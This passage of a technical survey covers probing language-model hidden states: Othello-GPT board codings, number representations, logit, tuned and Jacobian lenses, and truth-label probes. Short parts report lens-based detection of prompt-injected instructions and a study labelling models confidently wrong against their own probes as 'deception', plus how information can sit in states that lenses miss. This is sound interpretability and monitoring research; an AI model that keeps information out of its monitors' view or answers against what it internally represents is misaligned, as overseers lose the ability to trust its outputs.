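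Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They changed the hidden states by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe predicted a different disc on one square, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong predictions per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. For boards that legal play cannot reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

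### Mine, yours or empty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that the model used a simpler linear code. His *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so in both cases the neuron responded when D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

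This suggested a different probe target, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on this target, using the same model weights as the original study. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer they probed to 99.6% near the last layer. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gave 61.8%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model of the same size and got nearly the same figures.

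| Accuracy (%) at layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
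| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

If we code black and "mine" as $+1$ and white and "yours" as $-1$, a disc's colour is its ownership multiplied by the turn, which is $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The turn changes sign with every move, so black discs lie on the positive side of the ownership direction in half of the positions and on the negative side in the other half. As with $a$ and $ab$, a linear probe for colour finds almost nothing. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by combining a square's ownership with the turn, and Nanda speculates that the original study's probes did this.

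The black-and-white probes of Hazineh and colleagues classified 74.9% to 75.8% of squares correctly, but they did little better than chance on colour itself. A probe could score almost as high by recognising every empty square, which is the same in both codings, and guessing the colour of every disc at random. After $t$ moves, $4 + t$ of the 64 squares hold a disc, which averages about 53% over a full game, so such a probe would be right on $0.47 + 0.53/2 = 73.5\%$ of squares.

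Under the ownership coding, probe error also falls from 9.2% to 0.5% over the first six layers, while under the colour coding it stays flat. On its own, the flat colour result might suggest that the layers after the first add nothing to the board representation.

The colour probe fails only when the data mix both players' turns. On Black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label. Nanda found that linear probes trained only on odd moves or only on even moves were nearly perfect. The two probe directions were close to negations of each other, and each probe worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he reversed its output. A researcher who collected hidden states only on Black's turns would have found a linear representation of the board under either coding, and could not have told which coding the network used.

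Coding discs by ownership suits the model's task because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same, so a network that codes ownership can use one set of weights for both sides. Hazineh and colleagues found that most attention heads in the first four layers attended mainly to the moves of one player, either the one to move or the opponent. According to Nanda, Haoxing Du made the same observation about ownership in models that play Go. The coding is awkward for a person watching the game, because an untouched disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move.

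### Changing the board in the hidden state

Nanda and colleagues repeated the intervention experiment with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong predictions fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average fell to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

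The original and linear interventions both worked, so the original's success was not evidence for a nonlinear code. In any position, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing its owner. The linear intervention is more informative because it uses one fixed vector per square, regardless of whose turn it is. A fixed "black" vector would not work, because the direction needed to make a disc black reverses with every move.

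Interventions sometimes failed even where probes were accurate. Hazineh and colleagues edited the hidden state after one possible move to encode the board after a different move, one layer at a time, and checked whether the logits changed to match. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. By those layers, the model may have already used the board to choose its moves. In a model with only one layer, the board was linearly decodable, but edits did not change the moves.

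The board representation also doesn't account for everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, all the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move late in the game, so the network may use a shortcut to find them. Editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests the shortcut operates alongside that representation.

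Both sets of measurements on Othello-GPT are correct, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. The mistake was to infer from a failed linear probe for colour that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Ownership is linearly decodable from this network's hidden states and colour is not, which gives some information about how the network computes legal moves. The failure of the colour probe is no evidence that colour is missing, since ownership and turn together determine it. A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes, like the one in the original study, is a good reason to look for another coding.

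### Probing for the logarithm of a number

A number can be coded as its value, its logarithm or its digits. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. They trained ridge probes on the hidden states to predict the two inputs and the model's answer. In all experiments, they used $\log_2 x$ as the target instead of $x$. They chose it for numerical stability, because the numbers cover a wide range, and not because of a hypothesis about how models encode numbers.

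The probes had a high $R^2$ at every layer. Nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did not clearly outperform linear ones, unlike in Othello-GPT, so they gave no sign of a better coding. But when Zhu and colleagues converted the predictions back into numbers, fewer than half were within 1% of the true value at any layer.

These two results are compatible because the target's variance is large. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the logarithm still leaves a typical error of about 20% in the number itself. A probe that recovers only the number of digits would already reach an $R^2$ of 0.99, so the score on its own can't distinguish a representation of value from one of length. At the first layer, the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length, but by layer 10 of LLaMA-2-7B they followed the true values closely.

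Zhu and colleagues tested whether their probes relied only on the number of digits in the inputs. For each problem, they drew a random number with as many digits as the inputs and trained a probe to predict it. This probe, which could use only the length, consistently had larger errors than the probes for the real inputs, so the hidden states carry information about value beyond the digit count.

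In a sample like this one, the squared correlation between a number and its logarithm is about 0.30, because the 10-digit numbers contribute nearly all the variance of the raw values. If the hidden state held the logarithm along one direction and nothing else about the number, a linear probe for the raw value would get an $R^2$ of about 0.30, and a researcher might report that the model represents value poorly. A state that held only the raw value would give the same $R^2$ for the logarithm. Zhu and colleagues do not report a probe for the raw value, so their high $R^2$ shows that the logarithm is close to linearly decodable, but not that it is a better target than the raw value.

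### How the hidden states of numbers are spaced

One can also look at the distances between the hidden states, which requires no target. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then projected the hidden states onto a line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no target and picks the direction in which the states vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) picks the direction along which the states have the largest covariance with a target, here the number itself. With a single component, the PLS direction is the direction of $c$.

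They then measured how the gaps between successive groups grow along the line by fitting the gaps to $\alpha\beta^i$, where $i$ is the group's place in the sequence. If position on the line follows the number's logarithm, all the gaps are equal and $\beta$ is 1. If it follows the number's value, each gap is ten times the last and $\beta$ is 10. A $\beta$ below 1 means the spacing is more compressed than logarithmic spacing. As a control, they repeated the analysis with strings of random letters that had about as many tokens as the numbers.

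| Growth of gaps, $\beta$ | PCA, numbers | PCA, letters | PLS, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

For numbers, PCA gave values near or below 1 in every model, while PLS always gave larger ones. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that models space numbers roughly logarithmically and that a probe aimed at the raw value distorts this spacing. The distortion follows from the formula for $c$. The largest numbers are ten times the next group and dominate the covariance, so the PLS direction is mostly the one that separates them from the rest. Even so, the spacing along the PLS line was compressed in five of the six models. A $\beta$ of 2 means that position on the line grows roughly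 as $x^{0.3}$. The comparison is a little loose, since each method used the layer where its own fit was best, and the value for Mistral has a standard deviation of 8.28.

The letter strings complicate the PCA result because in Pythia they had almost the same $\beta$ as the numbers. Their order along the line matched their length (rank correlation 0.89) nearly as well as the numbers' order matched their value (0.94), so much of the compression in that model could come from the number of tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rank correlation for numbers was only 0.41, so the line barely orders them and its $\beta$ means little.

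*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a preregistered study by an independent researcher, provides better evidence that the spacing depends on size. It used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, all but one of which are single tokens in Llama-3-8B, so token count can't explain the result. Cacioli averaged each number's hidden state over five carrier sentences, then tested whether the distances between the 325 pairs followed the difference of the numbers or the difference of their logarithms. At the layers of Llama where the fit was best, the logarithmic difference explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distances, and the plain difference explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic difference also fit better at all 16 later layers in both Llama and Mistral. Digit count had a separate effect, but it explained 8% to 15% of the variance, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm.

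### Do the number studies disagree?

Cacioli presents his results as resolving a conflict between AlQuabeh and colleagues, who he says found logarithmic spacing, and Zhu and colleagues, who he says found that a linear target fits better than a logarithmic one. He argues that both are right. Distances between hidden states show the global spacing, whereas a probe tests whether values can be recovered locally, and a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. AlQuabeh and colleagues make a similar suggestion about earlier studies that used narrow ranges of numbers.

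Over a narrow range, a number and its logarithm are almost linearly related. Between 1,000 and 2,000, their squared correlation is 0.99, so it would be hard to tell the two targets apart in a study limited to that range. But this can't explain the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers spanned nine orders of magnitude and whose target was the logarithm. Their probe's success is what we would expect if the hidden states space numbers logarithmically. The apparent conflict comes largely from the word "linearly" in their title, which describes the map from the hidden state to the target, not the spacing of the numbers.

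A real conflict would not follow even if a probe for the raw value succeeded over the whole range. Suppose the hidden state for a number $x$ between 1 and 1,000 is

$$h = (\log_{10} x,\; x/10{,}000).$$

The first coordinate, which encodes the logarithm of $x$, runs from 0 to 3, while the second, which encodes $x$ linearly, runs only from 0 to 0.1. Distances between states therefore depend almost entirely on the logarithm. Yet an unpenalised linear probe recovers both $x$ and its logarithm exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1, because least squares can use a direction with very little variance, whereas distances mostly reflect the directions in which the states vary a lot. The two methods can therefore differ even if the difference isn't between global and local structure. A hidden state can hold several codings of a number, so a successful probe for one is not evidence against the others.

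With few examples, a probe may not test the target. Cacioli also trained a ridge probe for the logarithm, and it had an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer because the states have 4,096 coordinates and there were only 26 different numbers. A probe for the raw value, or for 26 random values, could fit about as well. He calls choosing a layer by this score degenerate and checks the direction against PCA instead.

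Interventions have not settled which coding the models use either. Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Mistral-7B at layers 14 to 19 along the probe direction for the answer, and the model then gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. Any direction along which numbers increase could produce this result, whether the coding is linear or logarithmic. A better test would check whether the same shift adds a fixed amount to every answer or multiplies it by a fixed factor. In the one example they print, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515, nearly double, but a single case can't distinguish the two.

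Cacioli shifted the hidden states along the logarithmic direction while the model compared two quantities. Llama's spacing was most clearly logarithmic at layer 23, but the shift there changed the answer probabilities only 1.2 times as much as shifts in random directions did. At layer 5, the ratio was about four. Mistral's ratios differed less, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one.

### Digits as targets

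A number is also a sequence of digits, and one can probe for each of them separately. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe work by Levy and Geva from 2024, who used circular probes and recovered individual digits accurately, though performance declined for larger numbers. In a circular code, the ten digits lie at equal intervals around a circle, with 9 next to 0:

$$d \;\mapsto\; \big(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\big).$$

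If a hidden state contained a digit only in this circular form, the result would again depend on the target. A linear regression for the two circle coordinates would have an $R^2$ of 1. A linear classifier with ten classes could also identify every digit, because each point on the circle lies further out than the others in some direction. But a linear regression for the digit's value would have an $R^2$ of only 0.63, because no axis puts the ten points in order from 0 to 9.

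Cacioli's division of the variance suggests that digit codes and logarithmic spacing can coexist, but it doesn't show which of them a model uses in arithmetic. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears on that question. They found that as a model reads a long number digit by digit, a probe can recover the value of the part read so far. After the third digit of 1234, for example, the hidden state encodes 123.

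They then gave Mistral-7B the problem 5678 + 1234 and replaced the layer-8 hidden state at one digit with the corresponding state from the number 9999. If the model used the encoded value of the partial number, replacing the state at the third digit should make it calculate with 9998. The model answered 6932, which is the sum for 5698. Replacing the state at the first or second digit instead gave the sum for 9678 or 5978, respectively. The value of the partial number was linearly decodable at these positions, but in this problem each replaced state affected the sum only through its own digit.

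## What does a probe aimed at the model's output logits show?

The logits are a known linear function of the final hidden state, so a researcher who probes for them doesn't have to guess how the network encodes them, as they would with a number or the state of a board square. The open questions are how early in the network the output becomes linearly decodable, and how to measure the error of a probe whose target has one component for every token in the vocabulary.

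### Why the last layer always succeeds

The logits are $z = W_U h_L$, so with enough data and no regularization, a linear probe trained on $h_L$ recovers the rows of the unembedding $W_U$ and reaches an $R^2$ of 1. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that for single-token answers the relation is exact up to rounding. Since this guarantees a high score at the last layer, a high score near the output is not a finding about the model, and only the way scores change across earlier layers is informative.

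The guarantee comes from the linear unembedding. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) showed this by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 with a small neural network in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, but a linear probe trained on its hidden states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged its embeddings in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

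The guarantee also applies only to logits. Suppose a model's logit margins on four yes-or-no questions are −6, −2, 2 and 6. If YES and NO are the only possible answers, the probabilities of YES are 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. Even at the last layer, a weighted sum that gives the margins exactly has an $R^2$ of only 0.89 for the probabilities, because converting margins to probabilities flattens both ends of the scale.

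### Error in logits and error in probabilities

The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A raw logit can therefore vary between inputs in ways that don't affect the output probabilities. If all the logits rise by 3 on some prompts, a probe for the raw YES logit has to predict that rise as well.

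The remedy is to subtract the mean of all the logits for each input. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) do this by multiplying the logits by $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Centred logits are still linear in $h_L$. A logit margin needs no centring, because subtracting one logit from another cancels the constant.

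Even after centring, squared error is not a good measure of how far two predictions differ. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the logits $(2, 0, -10)$ and $(2, 0, -5)$ have a squared difference of 25, or 16.7 after centring. Yet both give the first token a probability of about 88%, the second about 12%, and the third less than 0.1%.

The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

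$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is the average extra surprise from predicting with $q$ when the tokens follow $p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence from the first prediction to the second is only 0.0008 nats. If we instead change the second logit from 0 to 5, the squared difference is again 25, but the divergence is 2.3 nats, about 3,000 times as large.

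Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which are very unlikely in any context. A pooled $R^2$ over all the logits therefore mostly measures how well the probe predicts scores for tokens that the model would almost never produce. This pooled $R^2$ is a reasonable measure of what the hidden state contains, but a poor measure of whether the probe has found the model's prediction.

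### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a prediction from layer $\ell$ is to treat that layer as if it were the last. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the earlier hidden state:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The final state before normalisation is $h_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The lens has no trained weights, so it cannot overfit, but it cannot adapt to a layer that uses different coordinates. In GPT-2 it works fairly well, and its predictions approach the final output more or less steadily with depth.

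Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. It also systematically favoured some tokens. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's distribution over many texts, did the same for the model's final distribution, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

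The logit lens may give unreadable results at early layers for two reasons. Later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the network may rely on it as a constant. The coordinates of the hidden states also drift between layers, as their covariance matrices become less alike the further apart the layers are. An unreadable result at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is absent there.

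### The tuned lens

To correct for both problems, Belrose and colleagues train an affine map for each layer and keep the rest of the readout fixed:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts between the layers' coordinate systems. Training starts from the identity map and minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output, so training needs no labels. Reusing the unembedding also leaves fewer weights to train. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates and 50,257 tokens, $A_\ell$ has 0.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding would have 38.6 million per layer.

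The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output and removed them from the model's own computation. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is better evidence than the lens's low error that the model uses these directions.

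The layer profile still depends on which score is used. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied both lenses to models trained on protein sequences and found that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, while the KL divergence keeps falling as later layers adjust the probabilities. A researcher who counted only correct top predictions would place the end of the computation too early.

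Common tokens may dominate the KL target, so a lens might learn to predict mainly those. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) checked this by comparing each token's average probability under both lenses with its average probability in the final output. It concluded that the frequent tokens in early predictions reflect the hidden states and are not an artefact of training.

A more serious objection is that the target can leave out intermediate steps. Asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, a model might first work out "Norway" and then "krone". A hidden state that contains "Norway" also predicts "krone", and the tuned lens's training improves only the prediction of the final answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues observed that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.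 An early "krone" in the lens's output therefore shows that the answer is predictable from that layer, but not that the model has already computed it.

A tuned lens can also miss information that contributes to the answer, because an affine map cannot reproduce what later layers do nonlinearly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head scores low with both a tuned lens and the plain unembedding if its output turns into the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it.

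### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the *Jacobian lens* in 2026 to avoid training on the final answer. It replaces $A_\ell$ with an average derivative. For one prompt, one calculates how a small change in each coordinate of $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change each coordinate of the final-layer state at $t$ and later positions. This gives a square matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and prompts gives a fixed matrix for the layer:

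$$\bar J_\ell = E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $\bar J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, and the two agree at the last layer. The tuned lens shows which output tends to follow a hidden state, while the Jacobian lens shows which tokens the state tends to make more likely.

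These questions can have the same answer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the hidden states are Gaussian, the average derivative equals $\mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, where $y$ is the average of the final-layer states at the current and later positions. This is the weight matrix of a least-squares probe with $y$ as its target, so the lens is in effect that probe, obtained without training.

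For other distributions the two can differ greatly. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always $+1$ or $-1$, and later layers turn it into $\tanh(10h)$, which is practically $+1$ or $-1$ again. A least-squares probe gets a slope of 1 and predicts the output almost perfectly. But the function is nearly flat at both values, with a derivative below $10^{-7}$, so the Jacobian lens would show almost nothing. In a related measurement, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared the best linear predictor of what a layer adds to the residual stream with the average derivative of that addition. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.44 on real hidden states and 0.98 on synthetic states with the same mean and covariance.

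Averaging also removes effects that depend on context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction $v$ in the lens is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert \bar J_\ell\, v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how similar the effect is at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both similarities lie between 0 and 1. If a direction raises the logit of YES in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, $\rho_c$ is 0 and the direction does not appear in the lens, even if it determines every answer. A fixed direction for disc colour in Othello-GPT would be absent for the same reason.

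Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction's strength in the lens does not indicate how much of the hidden states' variance that direction explains. The derivative of the final normalisation differs between contexts, so, as *REVEAL* (2026) notes, averaging the derivatives of the final hidden state is not the same as averaging the derivatives of the logits.

### A study with 482 lenses

Researchers had previously applied trained lenses only to models of up to about 20 or 30 billion parameters, mostly with one lens per layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses on Llama-3.3-70B and smaller sets on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B. They placed six in each layer, covering the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward blocks. To save memory, they restricted each $A_\ell$ to the identity plus a matrix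 of rank 64. They also tried versions of the KL target that use fewer resources by scoring only some of the tokens.

One version keeps the model's 512 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Another calculates the contributions of the 256 most likely tokens exactly and estimates the rest from 256 random draws, weighted so that the result is right on average. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the trained lenses on GPT-2 Small by their KL divergence, in nats, from the model's full output distribution.

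| Training target | First four layers | Average of 12 layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.019 | 0.600 | 0.043 |
| 512 most likely tokens only | 1.631 | 0.903 | 0.050 |
| 256 most likely, 256 sampled | 1.062 | 0.637 | 0.067 |

At the last layer the target made little difference, and part of the gap there varied with the random seed. In the first four layers, dropping the unlikely tokens raised the error by 60%. A lens trained this way is not penalized for giving a high probability to a token outside the chosen 512, and that mistake is easier to make from early hidden states. Someone who saw only the second row would conclude that the prediction forms later in the network than the first row indicates, even though both rows come from the same model and hidden states.

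The study also shows that the output target only loosely determines the weights of a lens. On GPT-2 Small, a lens trained at rank 64 had a last-layer error of 0.043 nats, against 0.041 for one with an unrestricted matrix. But the unrestricted matrix was not close to rank 64, since cutting it down to that rank after training raised its error by 54%. Very different matrices can produce nearly the same predictions because they have to match only on states that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the probabilities.

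Pettyjohn and colleagues used the lenses to detect prompts with injected instructions from the sequence of predictions across layers, with an average AUROC of 0.997 on five tasks. Results were weaker on other tasks, such as science questions from the ARC-Easy set, where the AUROC on the 70B model was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the logit lens.

They also measured how often toxic tokens appeared in the lens predictions for each of the six component types in Llama-3-8B, then subtracted a toxicity direction from each type. The ranking by toxicity in the lens predictions and the ranking by how much the subtraction reduced toxicity had a correlation of −0.43, though with six items a value of that size could easily arise by chance. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks showed the least toxicity, but subtracting the direction from them reduced the toxicity of the model's text the most. Subtracting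 it from the blocks' inputs, where the lenses detected a lot of toxicity, made the text more toxic.

### A distance between hidden states

For small changes, the KL divergence gives a measure of distance between hidden states. If the logits change by a vector $\delta$, the divergence from the old prediction to the new one is exactly

$$D = \log \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i .$$

Expanding this for small $\delta$ leaves half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

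$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. A change that is the same for every token has no variance, so this measure needs no separate centring. Now let $J$ be the derivative of the logits with respect to the hidden state at some layer. A small change $\varepsilon$ in the hidden state changes the logits by $J\varepsilon$, so

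$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top (J^\top F J)\,\varepsilon .$$

In the six-state example with two coordinates, the logit margin equals $h_1$, and the metric $J^\top F J$ is $p(1-p)$ times $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. For state A, with a margin of 2, $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. Increasing $h_1$ by 1 changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.04 nats, which the metric's quadratic approximation puts at about 0.05. Changing $h_2$, the coordinate that the toxicity probe used, doesn't affect the output distribution.

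The formula is accurate only for small changes in the logits. A change of 5 is too large, so for the change from $(2, 0, -10)$ to $(2, 0, -5)$ it gives 0.00007 nats instead of 0.0008. Mudarisov and colleagues perturbed the hidden states of trained models and found that the formula predicted the divergence from the original output well for perturbations of moderate size. It was much worse at predicting changes in the loss on the actual next token. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the model's original prediction, so its first-order term vanishes there, whereas the loss on the actual token usually has a slope.

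This metric does not depend on how we write down the output. Suppose we recode the logits by a smooth invertible function with derivative $R$. The derivative with respect to the hidden state becomes $RJ$, and the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is $R^{-\top} F R^{-1}$. The recoding then cancels:

$$(RJ)^\top \big(R^{-\top} F R^{-1}\big)(RJ) = J^\top F J .$$

If we instead use plain Euclidean distance on the output, the metric becomes $J^\top R^\top R J$, which equals $J^\top J$ only if $R$ preserves lengths.

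For example, on a yes-or-no question, one small step in the hidden state might raise the logit margin by 0.1 when the probability of YES is 0.5, and another might raise it by the same amount when the probability is 0.99. The two steps have the same squared distance in the margin, but the first has about 640 times the squared distance in the probability. Under the Fisher metric, the first step's squared distance is about 25 times the second's, whether we calculate it from margins or from probabilities.

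*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same metric to steer models, looking for the change to a hidden state that alters one grammatical feature, such as verb tense, while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible. Using this metric instead of Euclidean distance reduced the unwanted divergence by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B.

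### Information that does not affect the next token

Mudarisov and colleagues call a direction *prediction-null* if moving the hidden state along it leaves the centred logits at the chosen position unchanged to first order. They found that, at almost every layer, perturbations along the most sensitive directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more than equally large perturbations along the others. The number of directions that matter for a prediction, estimated from the spectrum of $J^\top F J$, grew with depth but stayed far below the dimension of the hidden state.

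Directions with little effect on the next token can still carry information. Suppose a prompt gives a model a secret bit, and the next word will be "The" whatever the bit is. The model may store the bit at this position for attention to retrieve ten tokens later. A linear probe for the bit could have an AUROC of 1, while a lens that reproduced the next-token distribution perfectly would give the same output for both values of the bit. The Jacobian lens can detect some of this information because it includes effects on later positions, but only if those effects are similar enough across contexts that averaging doesn't cancel them.

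Even at the last layer, the logits can contain information that barely affects the prediction. If the unembedding maps no nonzero direction to zero, the full list of logits determines $h_L$. The secret bit could then change the logit of some very unlikely token from −10 to −5. A probe could recover the bit from the logits, but the bit would have almost no effect on the probabilities or the model's text.

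## What does a probe trained on correct answers find that the logits do not?

A probe trained on correct answers predicts a *truth label*, which records whether an answer is correct. Unlike a probe for the model's logits, it isn't certain to succeed at the last layer, because the model may not compute anything related to truth labels. Yet these probes are often more accurate than the models themselves, and many researchers have concluded that language models contain information about correctness that their answers don't reflect. That conclusion may not follow if they compare the probe only with the model's answers, because each answer is a single choice based on the logits, which can contain information that the choice discards.

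### Where probes and answers disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes with that of the models' own answers in two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. A model's answer was the option it gave the higher probability. The probe classified question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect from the last hidden state. It was more accurate than the model on all three datasets, by about one percentage point on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), 3 to 5 points on science exam questions (SciQ) and 12 to 21 points on true-or-false claims (CREAK).

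Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. They call a disagreement "confabulation" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, "deception" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and "heterogeneity" when the two do well on different questions. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't mean to imply intent. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Averaging the probabilities of the probe and the model, with a weight tuned for each dataset, beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs also contained information that the probe missed.

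The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the model had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but not on BoolQ. The result on CREAK has another possible explanation, because the models' accuracy there, 50% to 51%, could mean either that they couldn't tell true claims from false ones or that they gave nearly every claim the same answer.

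Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a measure that avoids this problem. For each question $q$, they take all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $a'$, and count how often a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,a')\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,a')\big].$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a question doesn't change $K_q$, so a general tendency to accept or reject answers has no effect. A model has *hidden knowledge* in their sense if some score computed from its hidden states has a higher average $K_q$ than every score computed from its output probabilities.

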